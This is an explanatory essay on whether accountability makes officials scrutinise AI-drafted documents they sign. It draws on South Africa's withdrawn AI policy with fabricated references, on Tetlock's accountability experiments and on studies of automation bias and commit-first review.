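# Accountability and prior commitment: what makes people scrutinise the AI-drafted work they sign

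## What does it mean to hold a signatory to account for AI-drafted work?

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a judgement to others, with consequences if the account is poor. A document's signatory is the person whose name or approval gives it authority, whoever or whatever drafted it. Signatories have always signed other people's drafts. Since late 2022, when large language models (programs that generate text by continuing it in a statistically likely way) came into general use, officials, executives, judges and lawyers have also signed text that a machine wrote in whole or in part, some without reading it closely. These models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce false statements, or references to works that do not exist, in the same fluent prose as everything else. The practical question is whether having to answer for a document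 leads its signatory to find such errors before it goes out.

### Who signed South Africa's AI policy, and who faced the consequences

On 26 April 2026 Solly Malatsi, South Africa's Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, withdrew a draft national policy on artificial intelligence that he had published for comment sixteen days earlier. The 86-page draft cited 67 sources, at least six of them fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Malatsi later testified that there were "up to a maximum of six", according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. The department's checks had flagged nothing. Article One, a civil rights group, wrote to the minister about the draft on 24 April, and News24 published the story the next day.

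Many people had approved the document by then. Cabinet passed it on 25 March, according to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026), and iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* lists President Cyril Ramaphosa among those who approved it. Daily Maverick pointed out at the time that the draft's entry in the Government Gazette, the official journal, carried Malatsi's signature.

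Malatsi directed the threatened consequences at others. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* carried a statement in which he promised "consequence management", the South African public service's phrase for disciplinary action, for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". According to Cape Argus (2026), he asked the director-general, the department's most senior official, to investigate and act against anyone responsible, so the inquiry was directed at officials below him from the start. Within days she had suspended two officials. They later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document, which they had not disclosed while drafting it.

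Malatsi told the public broadcaster that, as the executive authority, he took responsibility for the lack of robust oversight, ITWeb reported. On 26 May he appeared before a parliamentary committee and conceded, as quoted by ITWeb, that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". MPs worried that the two suspended officials might be scapegoats. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, rejected that description and stressed that a precautionary suspension implies no finding of guilt.

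Accountability was therefore split. The signatory explained in public, at some political cost, while the formal sanctions fell on people whose names the department has not released. There may be good reasons for that. If the drafters concealed their use of ChatGPT, they deprived everyone above them of a warning. But *The Hallucinated Policy*, by the public-participation group Dear South Africa, quotes a clause from the withdrawn draft itself under which accountability for AI systems "must ultimately point to an attributable official or entity". The Gazette entry already named such an official. Malatsi also formally withdrew the policy in his own name in June, in a notice that begins "I, Solly Malatsi" (ITWeb, 2026).

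### Other official documents with the same defect

The South African draft is unusual mainly because a government withdrew it. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials in the same week, after News24 examined a Cabinet-approved white paper on immigration. News24 found that 102 of the 148 references attached to the paper were fake, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). iAfrica reports that the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to Australia's employment department after confirming that generative AI tools had put errors into the footnotes and reference list. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained AI-hallucinated sources, and researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were incorrect. In the United States, Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in an August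 2026 opinion that health department notices on teen pregnancy cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions", as quoted in Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

Lawyers have also filed briefs with invented citations. The people who reported the errors in the official documents were mostly outsiders: a campaign group, journalists, academics and, in the American case, an attorney for the plaintiffs, who looked up all seven citations at issue and found fault with five. Internal reviewers may catch such errors too, but the ones they catch don't reach the newspapers. The attorney had an opponent's reason to look for errors, which the officials who approved the notices may have lacked.

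### How a signature becomes nominal

A signature is nominal when it gives a text authority but is not evidence that the signatory examined it. The signatory need not have been lazy. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi said in September 2026 that he had been "very, very robust in the feedback" on the policy from the first draft. A few days later, Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from the minister's own account of the failure. The two remarks are compatible, because a minister can argue over a policy's proposals without ever opening a source that supports them. The signature is then some evidence that the minister examined the proposals, but very little evidence that he checked the sources.

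Fabrications in AI-drafted text are easy to miss because they are fluent and fit the sentences around them. In one case described by Daily Maverick, the draft defended its categories of high-risk AI by citing "Müller Schmidt 2024" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. The journal exists, and so do scholars named Schmidt, but the article does not. Nothing on the page distinguishes the citation from a sound one, and a reader who knows the field slightly may find it more reassuring than a reader who does not know it at all.

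Errors can also go unnoticed because of where they appear. The Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use* explains that somebody seems to have generated the white paper's references afterwards and added them, since the body of the text does not cite them. The department argued that the policy itself was unaffected. That may be so, but a signatory could have read every paragraph of the white paper carefully without seeing any of the 102 fake entries in the reference list.

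Checking also takes time. Signing takes seconds, but looking up a reference takes perhaps five minutes. It takes longer when the work does not exist, because one failed search proves little and the checker has to try the journal's contents pages and the author's publication list before giving up. At five minutes each, the 67 South African references would have taken about five and a half hours. Most of that time would have gone on confirming entries that were fine, which is discouraging, and someone who checked only one reference at random would have had a 9% chance of finding one of the six bad ones.

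A partial check does much better than that figure suggests. Suppose that exactly six of the 67 references are fictitious and the signatory checks *n* of them at random. The chance of missing all six is the number of ways of choosing *n* references from the 61 real ones, divided by the number of ways of choosing *n* from all 67. Checking ten references therefore gives about a 64% chance of catching at least one fake, and checking twenty gives about 89%. In the Home Affairs list, checking two would have been enough for a 90% chance. In ENISA's report, where about one footnote in nineteen was bad, checking ten would have exposed a problem only about 42% of the time. The time needed to check every reference explains why nobody in Pretoria did so, but it does not explain very well why nobody spent an hour on a sample.

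Approval in stages probably helps to explain it. The policy went through drafting, internal review, the ministry and Cabinet, and at each stage people had reason to assume that someone earlier had done the tedious checking. Malatsi told MPs that no stage had produced any "red flags" about undeclared AI use or the referencing. The absence of red flags is close to worthless as evidence unless someone was looking for them, and each stage may have relied on the others to look.

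### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. The term comes from experiments on people using automated aids, and it covers two kinds of error.

An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, an AI editing tool corrects the grammar in a draft but gives no warning about a false citation, and the official assumes the bibliography is sound. A commission error is following the machine when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an official looks for a cited article on the journal's website and fails to find it, but keeps the citation because the chatbot supplied a volume and page numbers.

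These labels suit the South African drafters better than they suit the minister. The drafters knew that ChatGPT had been used on the document. Malatsi, by his own account, did not, and if that is right, he was relying on his subordinates, as ministers ordinarily do. Training people to distrust AI output may help someone who knows they are reading it, but it does not help a signatory who thinks a colleague wrote the text. This is a reason to require drafters to disclose what they used, as the department now intends to do. But Malatsi told MPs that some people will fail to disclose, intentionally or not, so the department also needs checks that do not depend on disclosure.

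### Accountability and three things that resemble it

A person is responsible for a task when it was their job and any failure is theirs. They can accept responsibility in a sentence without explaining anything, roughly as Malatsi did on television. Accountability requires an audience that can ask for reasons and judge them inadequate. This is closer to what happened in Parliament, where MPs complained that the department's presentation was too brief and focused on remedies when they wanted to know what had gone wrong.

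Legal liability is exposure to a legally enforceable penalty or claim. It can overlap with accountability, since a court often wants an explanation, but a party can also be held liable without giving one. Deloitte gave a partial refund for a defective report, but the refund did not by itself oblige any partner to describe how they had read the report before it went to the client. Liability also often falls on an organisation, although any reading has to be done by a person.

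Payment for accuracy involves no audience. A reviewer who gets a bonus for every error found has a reason to look, and is paid whether or not they could defend their method to anyone. Such a bonus also requires someone else to know how many errors there were, which is feasible for fake references but mostly not for bad arguments about data sovereignty. A signatory may face all four pressures at once, which makes the differences between them easy to miss in practice, and a study of one pressure is then weak evidence about the others.

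### What the effect of accountability depends on

Telling a signatory "you are accountable for this" leaves most of the arrangement unspecified. Four details matter for everything that follows.

- Who the audience is. A superior, an opposing lawyer and a newspaper will look at different parts of the same document. Cabinet members have every reason to discuss what a policy would do, and it took Article One and News24 to look up its sources.
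- Whether the signatory knows the audience's views. A minister who knows that colleagues want the policy published can satisfy them by agreeing. One who has no idea what the questioner favours has no ready-made position to adopt.
- When the signatory learns of the duty to answer. News that arrives before the reading can change the reading. After the signature it can only change the defence. Malatsi always knew in a general way that Parliament could summon him, but that is a long way from knowing, with the draft still on the desk, that someone will ask which references he opened.
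- Whether the signatory answers for process or for outcome. Under process accountability the question is how he or she reached the judgement: what was read, who checked it, what was done about doubts. Under outcome accountability the question is how the judgement turned out. A rule that fined a signatory for each fictitious reference, however diligent the review, would be of the outcome kind. The MPs who wanted to know how the references had got through drafting, review and publication were asking about process.

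### Committing to a review and committing to approve

Signatories can also bind themselves through a prior commitment, which is something a reviewer fixes before reading the draft, such as criteria, an independent answer or a plan of checks. For example, a signatory might commit to looking up twenty randomly chosen references and sending the draft back if any of them cannot be found. This commitment requires the signatory to do the checks but leaves the verdict open. A signatory who has instead promised that the document will come out has already settled the verdict, and may then read the draft mainly for reassurance.

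South Africa's second attempt has elements of both. In May the minister appointed a panel of seven experts, whose tasks include assessing the policy's evidence and references, and the department announced a timetable that would take the policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and to public comment in January 2027, as TechCentral (2026) reported. By September Malatsi had committed to putting the new draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027. Deadlines are useful, but each public announcement of one makes it more awkward to send a draft back, even though it doesn't commit the minister to approving the draft. The panel's remit creates no such pressure, but it is only advisory, and nothing in it requires the minister to open a reference himself before he signs.

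## How does expecting to justify a decision change the way people think?

People who expect to justify a decision may think harder about it. They may also work out what the listener would like to hear, or collect arguments for what they have already decided. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model, which predicts when to expect each response. In 1989 he and two colleagues tested its main predictions in one experiment. The results support a much narrower claim than "accountability improves judgement".

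### The social contingency model

Tetlock's model assumes that people want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 chapter. It also assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who save mental effort where they can. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) use these assumptions to predict how people will respond in three situations.

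When an official has not yet taken a position and knows what her audience thinks, the easiest way for her to hold an acceptable view is to adopt theirs. Tetlock called this habit the acceptability heuristic, and by using it she avoids weighing the arguments.

Someone who expects to justify a decision to an audience whose views she does not know must prepare for objections from any direction. She therefore looks for weak points in her own view before a critic can raise them, which is called pre-emptive self-criticism. The researchers allowed that she might instead take a bland middle position in the hope of offending nobody.

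Once she has told people where she stands, shifting towards the audience's view makes her look spineless, and listing the faults in her position gives her critics arguments to use against her. She then puts most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right, which is called defensive bolstering. People can mix these strategies, so the model predicts only which one will dominate.

### The 1989 experiment

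Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked them about four political issues of the day: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The unaccountable groups were told that their answers were confidential and untraceable. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this partner's views, some were told that the partner was consistently liberal on these issues, and some were told that the partner was consistently conservative.

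Half of the groups wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their position on seven-point scales, such as unfair to fair and foolish to wise. The other groups marked their positions first. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they took a position, so the experiment varied only the order of writing and deciding. It gives no direct evidence about people who decide first and only then learn that they will have to justify their decision.

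The researchers scored what people wrote for integrative complexity, which measures from 1 to 7 how many sides of an issue a person distinguishes and how well they connect them. A participant who called capital punishment barbaric, whatever the crime, scored 1. Another felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent, and scored 3 for seeing two sides without connecting them. A third compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt, and scored 5. Nobody scored 7. Two coders gave similar scores (a correlation of 0.87), and one did not know the hypotheses or which group a text came from.

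The table gives the average for each group. Higher attitude scores are more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaccountable) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

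Among people who wrote first, those facing an unknown audience scored 0.49 points higher than the unaccountable group. This difference, estimated from the test statistic at about 0.87 standard deviations, is large for social psychology but small on the scale itself. A score of 2 marks the transition towards seeing a second side, so the most self-critical group in the experiment was, on average, only beginning to qualify its opinions.

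Among people who had already stated a position, accountability lowered the complexity of their thinking whoever the audience was, although the result for the conservative audience was borderline. People accountable to an unknown audience therefore had the highest complexity score of all if they had not yet stated a position, and one of the lowest if they had. Stating a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also had an audience. Unaccountable participants scored about the same whether or not they had already stated a position, which the model had not predicted.

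All this happened with very little at stake, since the audience was a fellow participant and the worst anyone could expect was an awkward conversation. Accountable participants were still more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), though they also reported having more fun.

Participants shifted their attitudes towards their audience's views, as the acceptability heuristic predicts, but only if they wrote before stating their positions. In that group, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49 and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37, compared with 4.80 for the unaccountable group. Among people who stated their positions first, the averages were practically the same, at 4.71 for those expecting a liberal and 4.67 for those expecting a conservative.

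The shift appeared only after people had spent several minutes thinking and writing. This surprised the researchers, because someone who adopts the audience's view by reflex should do so just as readily when asked for a position straight away. The thoughts people wrote down leaned the same way. Those expecting a liberal listener listed 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, and those expecting a conservative listed 0.93. When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the attitude shifts shrank substantially but did not disappear. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that people had tried to see the issue as the listener would and had adopted some of that view themselves.

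The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive, since people who had already decided to agree would probably have listed agreeable thoughts too. If the conclusion is right, conforming takes thought, so a reviewer who is plainly thinking hard about a draft may be working out how to agree with it.

For people who sign AI-drafted text, the experiment's most important limit is that no participant had to find an error. The coders scored how people organised their opinions on questions that have no correct answer. A minister could write a note on AI regulation that scores 5 for complexity, weighing innovation against privacy and specifying when each should prevail, and still sign a reference list containing six invented articles. Finding those would require searching for the articles, which the complexity score does not measure.

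### When accountability helps, does nothing or does harm

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. In their account, accountability prompts self-critical thinking only under demanding conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached the judgement than in the judgement itself.

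Few arrangements meet all of these conditions. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Beck also quotes the review's warning that people who consider an audience illegitimate may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. Knowing that journalists will read a draft may therefore not make an official who regards them as enemies read it more carefully.

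Even when people think harder, the benefit depends on why they were making mistakes. Accountability helps if they were careless and already have the knowledge to do better. For example, Tetlock and Kim found in 1987 that accountable people predicted more accurately how others had answered a personality test, and had more realistic confidence in their predictions.

Extra effort does not help people who lack the necessary knowledge. For example, a signatory who has never heard that chatbots invent references will not learn this by reading the draft more carefully.

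Accountability can do harm when people err by using information they should ignore or by choosing whatever is easiest to defend. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) lists studies in which accountable people became more susceptible to "superficially plausible but specious reasoning", a worrying finding for anyone reviewing fluent AI drafts. Hall (2015) adds two other harms, increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) kept the same division into help, no effect and harm.

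The clearest example of harm is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of a relevant one. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict, among other things, the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, which was either 3 or 31. Others also learned facts that at least 80% of judges in a pretest had rated as useless for predicting his grades, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. Half the participants expected an interview about how they had used the information. The researchers told everyone that the information might not be useful, and that anyone who thought so should guess the university average of about 3.0.

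Unaccountable students who knew only Robert's study hours made predictions 0.575 grade points away from that average. Adding the irrelevant facts cut this distance by 45%, to 0.315. Among accountable students, it fell by 82%, from 0.62 to 0.11. The pattern was nearly the same in a second task, which asked whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, with drops of 38% and 82% respectively.

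Accountable students gave more extreme predictions when the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way, and they did not give more cautious ones when they had only the study hours. This suggests that they were not simply playing safe. They seem to have worked hard to interpret the irrelevant facts. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality, and another that his failure to date anyone for longer than two months showed emotional instability.

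Their written impressions also scored higher for integrative complexity, 2.10 against 1.50, and the students with more complex impressions tended to dilute their predictions more. So higher integrative complexity, which participants facing an unknown audience had shown in the other 1989 experiment, went with worse judgement in this one.

Dilution may contribute to commission errors. For example, a reviewer might keep a citation that a search failed to find because it includes a volume and page numbers. Tetlock and Boettger did not test anything like this, but their result suggests that a reviewer anxious to take everything into account could give such details too much weight.

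### How well the findings hold up

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but cautioned that the findings do not always transfer to public administration. The team screened 6,559 records and read 594 articles in full, according to the review's supplement (Aleksovska, 2019). Because the search covered published work, and experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, a count of positive findings probably overstates the benefits of accountability somewhat.

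The samples are a further reason for caution. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a later experiment with Dutch professionals, cites figures from the review showing that 83% of the research on accountability and judgement comes from the laboratory and 73% used students. The effects are also consistently larger in students than in professionals. The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide, which is a good sign in a reviewer but doesn't establish that their decisions are better.

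The Dutch researchers adapted a 1983 experiment in which Tetlock asked students to judge a murder suspect. They replaced the murder with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation and asked participants how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, nine on each side, under a time limit and without taking notes. They gave a likelihood from 0 to 100 and justified it from memory. The three samples were 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals.

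Accountability had no effect in the first two samples, apparently because some participants missed or disregarded the notice, placed among the other instructions, that someone would assess their judgement. The researchers made it much harder to overlook for the judges and lawyers. In that sample, the accountable participants expected to explain their judgement face to face to peers and professors in the same workshop. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual mistakes, but were no more likely than the others to weigh the two sides against each other.

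This result is more encouraging for signatories than those from 1989, because the researchers counted mistakes and the participants judge cases for a living. But it comes from one modest sample, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. The participants also made the mistakes themselves, while recalling a file they could trust, whereas someone checking an AI draft has to find mistakes that are already there. The failure in the first two samples may be just as useful to know about, since many organisations announce accountability the same way, in a line of guidance that people read once or not at all.

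### Accountability compared with payment

If accountability is only an incentive, an organisation could get the same care by paying for it. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, tested accountability and monetary incentives separately on 166 people in Rotterdam. Half expected to take their completed questionnaire to another room, where an experimenter would interview them about their choices. The other half answered anonymously. In each half, some participants made hypothetical choices, while the others had a one-in-five chance that the experimenter would play out one of their choices for real money.

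One task described the same choice in two ways on the same page. In the first version, people received €20 and chose between a certain €5 more and a 25% chance of €20 more. In the second, they received €40 and chose between a certain loss of €15 and a 75% chance of losing €20. In both versions, they could end up with €25 for certain or take a gamble that left them with €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise. Anyone who chose the certain amount in one version and the gamble in the other was inconsistent.

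Inconsistency was more common among unaccountable participants (54%) than accountable ones (38%). Real money made no detectable difference. Accountable participants also spent almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire. The effect on consistency was small (a correlation of 0.16), but the task, like proofreading, rewards a reader who notices that two passages on a page describe the same thing.

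Money did make people less willing to gamble to avoid a loss, whereas accountability had no overall effect on this. In another task, people chose between a bet on one event and a bet that needed several events to go their way. Accountability moved them towards the single event, which was the better bet. Money moved them weakly in the other direction, and the two combined had no significant effect. The published version, *Separating real incentives and accountability* (Vieider, 2011), kept these conclusions. An office that adds a bonus for accuracy to a duty to explain cannot assume that the two will reinforce each other.

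### Professionals know whom they answer to

In a laboratory, the experimenter can invent an audience whose views participants don't know. People in organisations usually know a good deal about their superiors, including what kind of argument impresses them. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, showed the effect this knowledge can have in an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. The staff gave private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected to justify their predictions.

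Accountability widened the difference between departments in how much weight they gave the consumer research. Research and account staff, whose supervisors favour numbers, gave it more weight when they were accountable. Creative staff, whose colleagues value empathy and personal judgement, gave it less. Each group needed to know only which way of reaching a prediction its superiors respected, not which prediction they wanted. Brown called this "policy bolstering" and noted that it could make agreement harder in a mixed group.

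Unlike the students in the dilution experiment, these professionals responded to accountability by relying more on their own judgement when the consumer research was poor, which looks like a sensible way to treat weak evidence. Accountability also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas it had made the students less confident. An accountable expert who sounds sure of a document may therefore be no more likely to be right about it.

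Fear of punishment does not seem necessary for this kind of adjustment. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied 761 decisions by administrative leaders in Denmark under forms of accountability that carried no penalty. External motives and concern for the relationship with the audience together explained how the leaders responded.

### Two economic models of conformity

Tetlock and Mellers raise the same problem for intelligence analysts, who may learn to support politicians' mistaken views if their agency rewards them for satisfying policymakers. They cite the economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which shows how this can happen even when the boss wants the truth.

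In Prendergast's model, a manager wants a worker to investigate something but cannot check his findings against the facts. She has her own impression, so she rewards him when his report agrees with it. If he has no idea what her impression is, his best chance of matching it is to investigate and report honestly, because her impression has some connection with the facts. Once he has some idea of what she thinks, he does better by slanting his report towards her opinion. A bigger reward then makes him work harder but also slant the report more.

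Suppose, for example, that a minister's impression of a draft is right three times in four, and that a deputy thinks the draft equally likely to be sound or unsound before he reads it. After reading it, he is 70% sure that it is unsound. If he does not know her impression, an honest report will agree with it with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. Reading the draft has therefore raised his chance of agreeing with her by ten percentage points, from 0.50. If he knows that she likes the draft, he can agree with her every time by recommending approval, so reading it does not improve his chance.

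The calculation also depends on the minister having looked at the draft herself. If she has not, and her impression is right only half the time, an honest report will agree with it half the time regardless of what the deputy has read. Keeping her opinion secret would not help, because agreement with someone who has not examined the text is not evidence about the text.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, describes how an agent can be led to conform even when the principal she works for has no opinion to conform to. The agent has private information about the right thing to do, and the principal is judging how able she is. Some actions are more typical of able agents than of less able ones. If the principal can see the action, an agent whose information favours a less typical one has a reason to ignore that information, because acting on it would make her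 look less able. In the worst case, every agent takes the action typical of able agents, so the principal gets worse decisions and learns nothing about who is able. If the principal sees only the results, the agent looks most able by getting good ones, so she uses her information.

In a ministry, clearing a draft on time tends to look competent, while sending it back because the footnotes seem suspect can look fussy. So an official who wants to seem capable may clear a draft despite her doubts. If she would have approved it regardless, her approval is no evidence that the draft is sound.

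### A subordinate who knows that the minister wants approval

Officials working on South Africa's second AI policy know what their minister wants because he has publicly committed to a deadline for it. A subordinate reviewing a text in that position knows the audience's view and may not yet have formed his own. These are the conditions for the acceptability heuristic, and both economic models predict the same behaviour.

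Prendergast's account and the 1989 experiment differ on what the subordinate privately believes. Prendergast's yes-man knows what he found and reports something else, so a colleague who asked him in confidence could still get the truth. Many participants in the 1989 experiment seem to have moved their own opinions some way towards the listener's, so they may have had no private doubt left to share with a colleague. Tetlock told Beck that some people move towards the audience's view without noticing, while others make "elastic-band shifts" and return to their own view once the audience has gone. Nobody has measured which kind is more common among officials reviewing drafts.

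The argument applies less well to invented references than to policy judgements. A minister who wants a draft approved does not want false citations in it, and her staff know that. A subordinate who found one would probably report it, since the minister would rather hear about it from him than from a newspaper. Her wish for approval is more likely to keep him from looking for false citations than to make him hide one. A search would take hours and could only delay the draft, and if he doesn't search, he has nothing to conceal when he recommends approval.

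Real officials also answer to several audiences at once, and a minister and a parliamentary committee may want opposite things. Beck reports Tetlock's view that such checks should in principle encourage more complex thought, but that too many can paralyse a decision. He also warned against simply extrapolating from laboratory results, because politicians actively try to influence their audiences and can present conformity as responsiveness, or stubbornness as principle. A subordinate's position is simpler than a politician's, because he sees the minister every week and the committee may never learn his name.

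## What should a reviewer commit to before reading the draft, and what should wait?

Before opening a draft, a reviewer can usefully decide what she thinks it should say, how she will judge it and what she will look up. She should wait to reach a verdict, and to make any public statement that would make the verdict awkward to change. Some of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. This helped those who knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence, but did little for those who found out afterwards.

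### Learning of the duty to answer before or after the evidence

Tetlock tested this in 1983, in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*. He asked 72 people to act as jurors and judge a murder suspect. They read evidence for and against him in different orders, then had two minutes to think before recalling it. One group did not expect to justify their judgement. Another learned before reading that they would have to, and a third learned this only after reading.

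People gave too much weight to whatever they had read first when nobody expected them to justify their judgement, which psychologists call a primacy effect. The effect disappeared among those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgement, and Tetlock and Boettger add that accountability also improved their memory of the evidence. According to Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, only the group that knew in advance benefited. The third group was told only after reading the evidence. By then they had presumably interpreted the later evidence in the light of the earlier, and thinking harder did not undo that.

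The 72 people were split into three groups of only about 24, so the result needed support from another study. Tetlock and Kim (1987) provided some in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted their answers to another 16. Accuracy and realistic confidence improved among participants who knew before seeing the first set that they would have to justify their predictions, but not among those who learned afterwards. This task is closer to reviewing a draft than the murder case is, because each prediction was either right or wrong.

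The Dutch remake of the murder experiment complicates the account of first impressions. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, students and regulators were swayed by the evidence they read last, not first, probably because they gave their judgement without a two-minute pause. The regulators' experience did not protect them from this effect, which was, if anything, slightly stronger among them than among the students. They did recall the case more accurately, with almost half making no mistakes, compared with 8% of the students.

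Unlike Tetlock's jurors, a signatory can reopen the draft when she learns that someone will question her about it. But if she has already signed, rereading can only reveal problems she missed.

### How support for a text becomes a position to defend

People often put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company executive allocating development money. Some chose which division to fund, while others inherited an earlier executive's choice. Students put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

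In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Fox and Staw added pressure from other people. Business students played administrators whose policy was going badly, and the researchers varied how secure their jobs were and how strongly others resisted the policy. Those with insecure jobs and severe resistance were the most likely to commit more resources to the policy, according to *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti's summary of a later review by Staw. They had already acted, so retreating would have proved the sceptics right, though a sceptical audience might otherwise have made them reconsider.

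Persisting can also be a reasonable bet on one's reputation. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti describe a study in which observers gave their highest ratings to administrators who stuck to a policy that eventually succeeded. In another, people stopped investing when the outlook was bleak, but continued if they could blame an outside cause and still had some hope of recovery. An official who discovers invented references in a policy she has defended can likewise blame the software and hope that the rest of the text is sound. She may be right about both, even though she hasn't checked the rest.

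Criminal prosecutors face a similar problem, because charging a suspect commits them to a theory of the case, though they still have a duty to remain objective. O'Brien (2009), in *Recipe for Bias*, describes the Central Park jogger case, in which a jury convicted five teenagers who had confessed to a 1989 attack and then recanted. In 2002 another man confessed, and his DNA matched the evidence. A prosecutor and a detective from the original investigation still rejected the conclusion that the five were innocent. O'Brien cautions that tracing one decision to a psychological bias is as difficult as tracing one storm to climate change.

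She also reports that some prosecutors' offices require a written explanation when a trial ends in acquittal but not when it ends in conviction. A ministry creates the same imbalance if it asks officials to explain why they returned a draft but never why they approved one, which makes approval the easier choice before they have read the draft.

None of these experiments involved reviewing a document. But together with the 1989 finding that accountable people defend positions they have already stated, they give good reason to expect that a minister who praises a draft before reviewing it will look for ways to justify the praise. She can safely announce when she will decide and what standards she will apply. If she also announces a publication date, she should say that it depends on the review.

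When someone has already endorsed a text, it may be better for someone else to review it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found conditional support, in a working organisation, for making different people responsible for the first decision and for later ones. The new reviewer still has to feel free to disagree, which is doubtful if her superior endorsed the text.

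Another remedy is to make it less embarrassing to reverse a decision. Simonson and Staw (1992) note that decision makers are reluctant to expose their errors to others. In their experiment, one method that reduced escalation was setting a minimum target in advance, with the understanding that missing it would lead to a change of policy. A reviewer can do much the same by writing down, before she reads the draft, what finding would make her refuse to sign. If she finds it, she can return the draft because her rule requires it, without having to reverse herself.

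### Writing down one's own answer first

In commit-first review, the reviewer records her own judgement before seeing the machine's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested some of these techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The study showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

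One design asked people to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People disliked the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An organisation that introduces commit-first review should therefore expect complaints, and the reviewers who most need it may gain the least.

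*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and they found it less useful. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer, which suggests that it may add less time than reviewers fear, at least for short tasks.

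A trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), found no statistically significant difference between clinicians who saw a large language model's opinion first and those who gave their own first. The trial gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85% and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, so clinicians who were swayed by it usually moved towards a better answer.

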